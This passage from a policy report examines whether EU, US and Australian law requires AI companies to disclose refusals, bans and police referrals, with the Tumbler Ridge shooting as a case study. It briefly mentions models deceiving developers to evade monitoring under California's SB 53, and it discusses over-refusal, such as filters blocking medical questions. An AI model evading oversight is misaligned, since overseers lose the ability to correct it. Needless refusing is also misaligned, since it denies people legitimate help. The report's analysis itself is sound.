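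OpenAI has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken security or expose trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) mentions a second right, open to more researchers, to collect anything publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This right will be of little use for studying refusals because most chats are private.

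### Refusals in the text of the Act

The six-monthly reports cover "content moderation". The Act defines this as detecting and addressing content from users ("recipients of the service") that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. An account ban clearly fits, because the definition gives suspending or closing an account as an example.

A filter that blocks the phone spyware request arguably fits as well. The user provided the prompt, and the filter detected that it broke the rules and addressed it by blocking it. But the Act's examples, such as removing or demoting a post, all restrict what users contribute, whereas a refusal leaves the prompt in the conversation and withholds an answer.

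A filter that blocks the model's answer is even harder to bring under the Act, because the user didn't write the answer. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) points out that chatbot users provide only the prompt and the system generates the rest. Stanusch and colleagues treat chatbot refusals as moderation for research purposes but accept that the Act was written for users' content. Anthropic says the protections it trains into Claude also apply to parts of the service outside the Act's scope.

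A regulator could use one phrase to argue for wider reporting. The reports must include measures affecting users' information and their ability to provide it, "and other related restrictions of the service". A switch to a weaker model could be such a restriction, but a company could reply that "related" limits the phrase to restrictions on users' information.

The rules on statements of reasons are clearer. Only online platforms must file them in the EU's public database, so being a search engine does not by itself create that duty. Even the duty to give users a statement applies only to hosting services, which store information at a user's request.

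In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service as well as a search engine, because it stores prompts so that users can return to their conversations. They cite Hacker and colleagues, who argue against this view on the grounds that the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that point for the answers but not for the prompts.

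Even if they are right, most refusals would stay out of the database. A private prompt doesn't reach the public, so storing it doesn't make ChatGPT a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse think custom GPTs in the public store meet the definition of a platform. On that view, OpenAI would have to file a statement when it removed someone's GPT for breaking the rules, but not when ChatGPT refused to write spyware.

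Treating chatbots as hosts would also have a drawback. Hosting services are generally not liable for illegal material that users store until they know about it. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* warns that classifying ChatGPT as a platform could have extended this protection to text that OpenAI's own model writes. The Verfassungsblog article presents such protection as a reasonable exchange for stronger duties, though people harmed by a chatbot's answers might disagree.

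It is also unclear how far the designation covers ordinary conversation. The Next Web, citing Politico, suggests that it would cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but might not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system" of the search engine. The Commission had not published the full decision when they wrote.

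OpenAI listed both the chat interface and search among the services covered by its 2025 EU report, which will make it harder for the company to argue that chat is wholly outside the Act. But if the new duties apply only when ChatGPT searches the web, they could leave out most refusals, because a filter or model can refuse before any search.

### Private records under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but not to publish them. This requirement covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Regulators can ask to see the logs. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it refuses requests.

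Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious damage to health, to national authorities. The European Commission originally said this duty would start in August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change the Act's general start date, but the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

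Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Next Web reports that enforcement began a year later, with questions to companies about their security procedures. If a model helped someone carry out a deadly attack, the developer might have to report it, but it would not have to report that a filter had blocked thousands of questions about cancer. The public has no right to read these reports.

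### American reporting laws

California comes closest to requiring a public count of interventions. Its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which may include general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users, and the office must post the data online. A Washington State law passed in 2026 requires operators to publish a similar count on their own websites.

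These counts will have the same weaknesses as other totals. If one chatbot sends 50,000 crisis messages in a year and another sends 5,000, the first may have more users in distress, or it may show a helpline number to anyone who types "this homework is killing me". The California law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but not to publish how many people their systems missed.

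California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much rarer events. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

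None of these laws requires a count of refusals. A state that wanted to require one would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

### X Corp. v. Bonta

The leading case began with a 2022 California law, AB 587, which required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state's attorney general, who would publish the reports. Companies had to disclose whether and how their terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics for those categories, including how many posts they had flagged, how many they had acted against, and how many appeals had succeeded.

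X sued in 2023. The trial judge declined to block the law, relying on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about advertising by lawyers. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome. The judge thought the reports met that test.

In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It reasoned in three steps:

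1. The reports were not commercial speech. They didn't propose a sale, and they went beyond the terms of an existing one by making companies express views on how to treat controversial speech.
2. The more lenient *Zauderer* test therefore didn't apply. Because the law compelled speech on particular subjects, California had to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
3. The law probably failed that test, because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways. The court suggested, for instance, that a company might disclose a sample of removed posts without saying whether it considered them hate speech.

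California settled in February 2025. It agreed not to enforce the provisions on those categories and paid about $345,000 towards X's legal costs. Companies still have to file their terms of service.

The ruling didn't end compulsory reporting. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases to the state, treating those reports as commercial speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block, during xAI's challenge, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. X has also sued over a New York law that closely resembles AB 587.

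A law requiring developers to report refusals of "hate speech" and "disinformation" would have the same problem as AB 587. A developer would have to decide which refused prompts fit the state's labels, and so reveal its opinion on disputed political questions.

A duty to report the total number of filter blocks and model switches would have a better chance. Users pay for these services, and how often they get a weaker model than the one they chose is a fact about the product. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, which strengthens the comparison with consumer disclosures. A developer could reply that deciding what its model will say is an editorial choice, and that even a bare count invites political pressure. The Supreme Court gave the first argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it said that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about what to include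 in their feeds. It didn't decide whether a chatbot's answers have the same protection.

A requirement to publish false-refusal rates is more doubtful because the developer would have to publish a judgment about its own mistakes. A state could reduce the problem by asking instead how often reviewers reversed a refusal, which is a matter of record.

A requirement to publish an itemised log would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a requirement to publish totals. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court accepted most of a Florida law's disclosure rules but blocked a duty to explain every moderation decision to the user, because the volume of decisions and the possible penalties made it too burdensome. The Fifth Circuit upheld a similar duty in Texas. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the cases back, so the disagreement remains.

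The Ninth Circuit's suggestion of publishing sample posts would not work well for chatbots either, because a refused prompt may contain private details, such as someone's illness, while a removed post was usually public already. Giving records only to a regulator may still raise First Amendment issues. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a separate 2024 case about children's online safety, the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to risk assessments that companies would have shown only to the state.

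### Australia's notices to AI companies

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require a company to report once or at regular intervals on how it meets the government's safety expectations, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. The regulator can choose its own questions and then publish a summary. Companies that don't answer risk civil penalties.

In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to four providers of AI companions: Character.AI, Chai, Chub and Nomi. It asked how they protected children from sexual conversations and from material encouraging suicide or self-harm, and published a summary of their answers in March 2026. The notices reached smaller companies that would be far below the EU's threshold of 45 million users.

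An earlier notice to X shows what direct questions can reveal. eSafety reported in January 2024 that X had reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct. eSafety understood these to be Australian accounts. X said it had not placed them under extra scrutiny. A routine total of bans would have revealed none of this, because it doesn't count accounts that a company later reinstates.

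Companies can still give poor answers. In 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer some questions about child sexual abuse material, and X lost its court challenges. The fine shows that a regulator can detect a blank or evasive answer, but a plausible false one would be much harder to catch without access to X's systems.

eSafety could ask an AI company how many users received a weaker answer without being told, or how many ban appeals were still undecided. But this flexibility can prevent readers from comparing companies, for example if eSafety asks one about bans in March and another about crisis messages in October. eSafety also decides what to ask and what to leave out of the summary.

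### The Tumbler Ridge case

Referrals to the police are hard for any of these systems to handle, because the most important details are also the most dangerous to publish. The best-known case is the 10 February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people.

OpenAI has confirmed the main reports described earlier, including the ban in June 2025 and the attacker's second account. It said it considered telling the police at the time of the ban but concluded that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack. Later that month, it told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account to the police under its revised rules.

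Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had investigated 1,000 accounts for possible violence in the first half of 2025 and referred 50 of them. A public report would have listed 950 cases that OpenAI investigated but did not refer, including the attacker's. Readers could have asked whether a referral rate of 5% was too low, but they would have had no reason to suspect the attacker's case in particular.

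A record sent to a regulator could have included the reason for each decision and whether staff had disagreed. If OpenAI had delivered it by the end of August 2025, the regulator would have had more than five months to notice that reviewers had wanted to call the police and the company's leaders had decided against it. The regulator could then have asked OpenAI to reconsider. It might also have agreed with the leaders, since it could not have predicted what would happen in February any better than they could.

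An auditor who read 100 of the 950 cases at random would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing this one. A better method would be to read every case in which leaders overruled staff. If there were 20 of those, the auditor could compare them all with the 50 referrals to see whether OpenAI had applied its threshold consistently. The auditor could also have tested how well OpenAI stopped banned users from opening new accounts.

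Auditors should review cases like these without knowing what happened afterwards. Among 950 frightening conversations, the one that preceded a massacre looks obvious in hindsight. An auditor who knew the outcome might recommend a threshold that would send police to hundreds of people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

Auditors and regulators should also examine the referrals themselves. In the Brazilian case, the man's lawyer complained that investigators had received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A public count would include that referral but not show what OpenAI had sent. An auditor could check whether the company had given the police enough context, and a regulator could ask police forces how many referrals had proved groundless.

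If a regulator's file named all 950 people, and officials could pass those names to the police, OpenAI would in effect have referred everyone it had decided not to refer. The file should therefore omit names and account details unless the regulator has a specific legal reason to ask for them.

EU law may eventually require more referrals to the authorities. The Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to inform them promptly of any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime need only be likely, whereas OpenAI looks for a risk that is both imminent and credible. Whether this duty applies to private chats depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, which is unsettled. The Act also doesn't list these notifications among the figures companies must publish, so referrals could rise sharply in Europe without appearing in any required report.

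### The public, researchers and regulators

| Who sees the records | What they can check | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether totals change, agree with other published figures and support the company's claims | Misleading comparisons, identification of people in small categories, clues for abusers |
| Approved researchers | Whether similar requests get similar treatment, across languages, subjects or groups of users | Leaks, and a company narrowing the data it provides |
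| Regulators and auditors | Whether individual decisions followed the rules, and whether the company's figures match its internal records | State surveillance, political pressure on what chatbots may say, findings that stay secret |

Regulators can see the most and can punish a company for giving them false information, but they also have their own interests. A government that dislikes a chatbot's answers about an election could use its access to press for more refusals, and the public might never find out. Developers should therefore count government requests to change what a chatbot refuses, as well as requests for user data. Under the EU's rules, companies already report orders from member states to remove illegal content or provide information, though these counts would not include informal pressure. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 31 government orders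 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI reported none for all of 2025.

Researchers are less able to punish companies but less likely to use the records against users. They can ask questions that would embarrass a regulator as well as a company, such as whether refusals rose after a minister's complaint. The EU's conditions on funding and independence make it harder for a company to choose friendly researchers. But approval can be slow, and a researcher who waits a year for data about a faulty filter may find that the developer has already replaced it.

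Members of the public have the least information, but they don't need anyone's approval to examine what is published. A patient group can notice that a company's published figures on blocked medical questions don't match what its members experience, and can ask a regulator to investigate. German officials found Facebook's missing complaints partly by comparing two reports that anyone could read. If only the regulator has a record, outsiders can't make that comparison or tell whether the regulator has made it.
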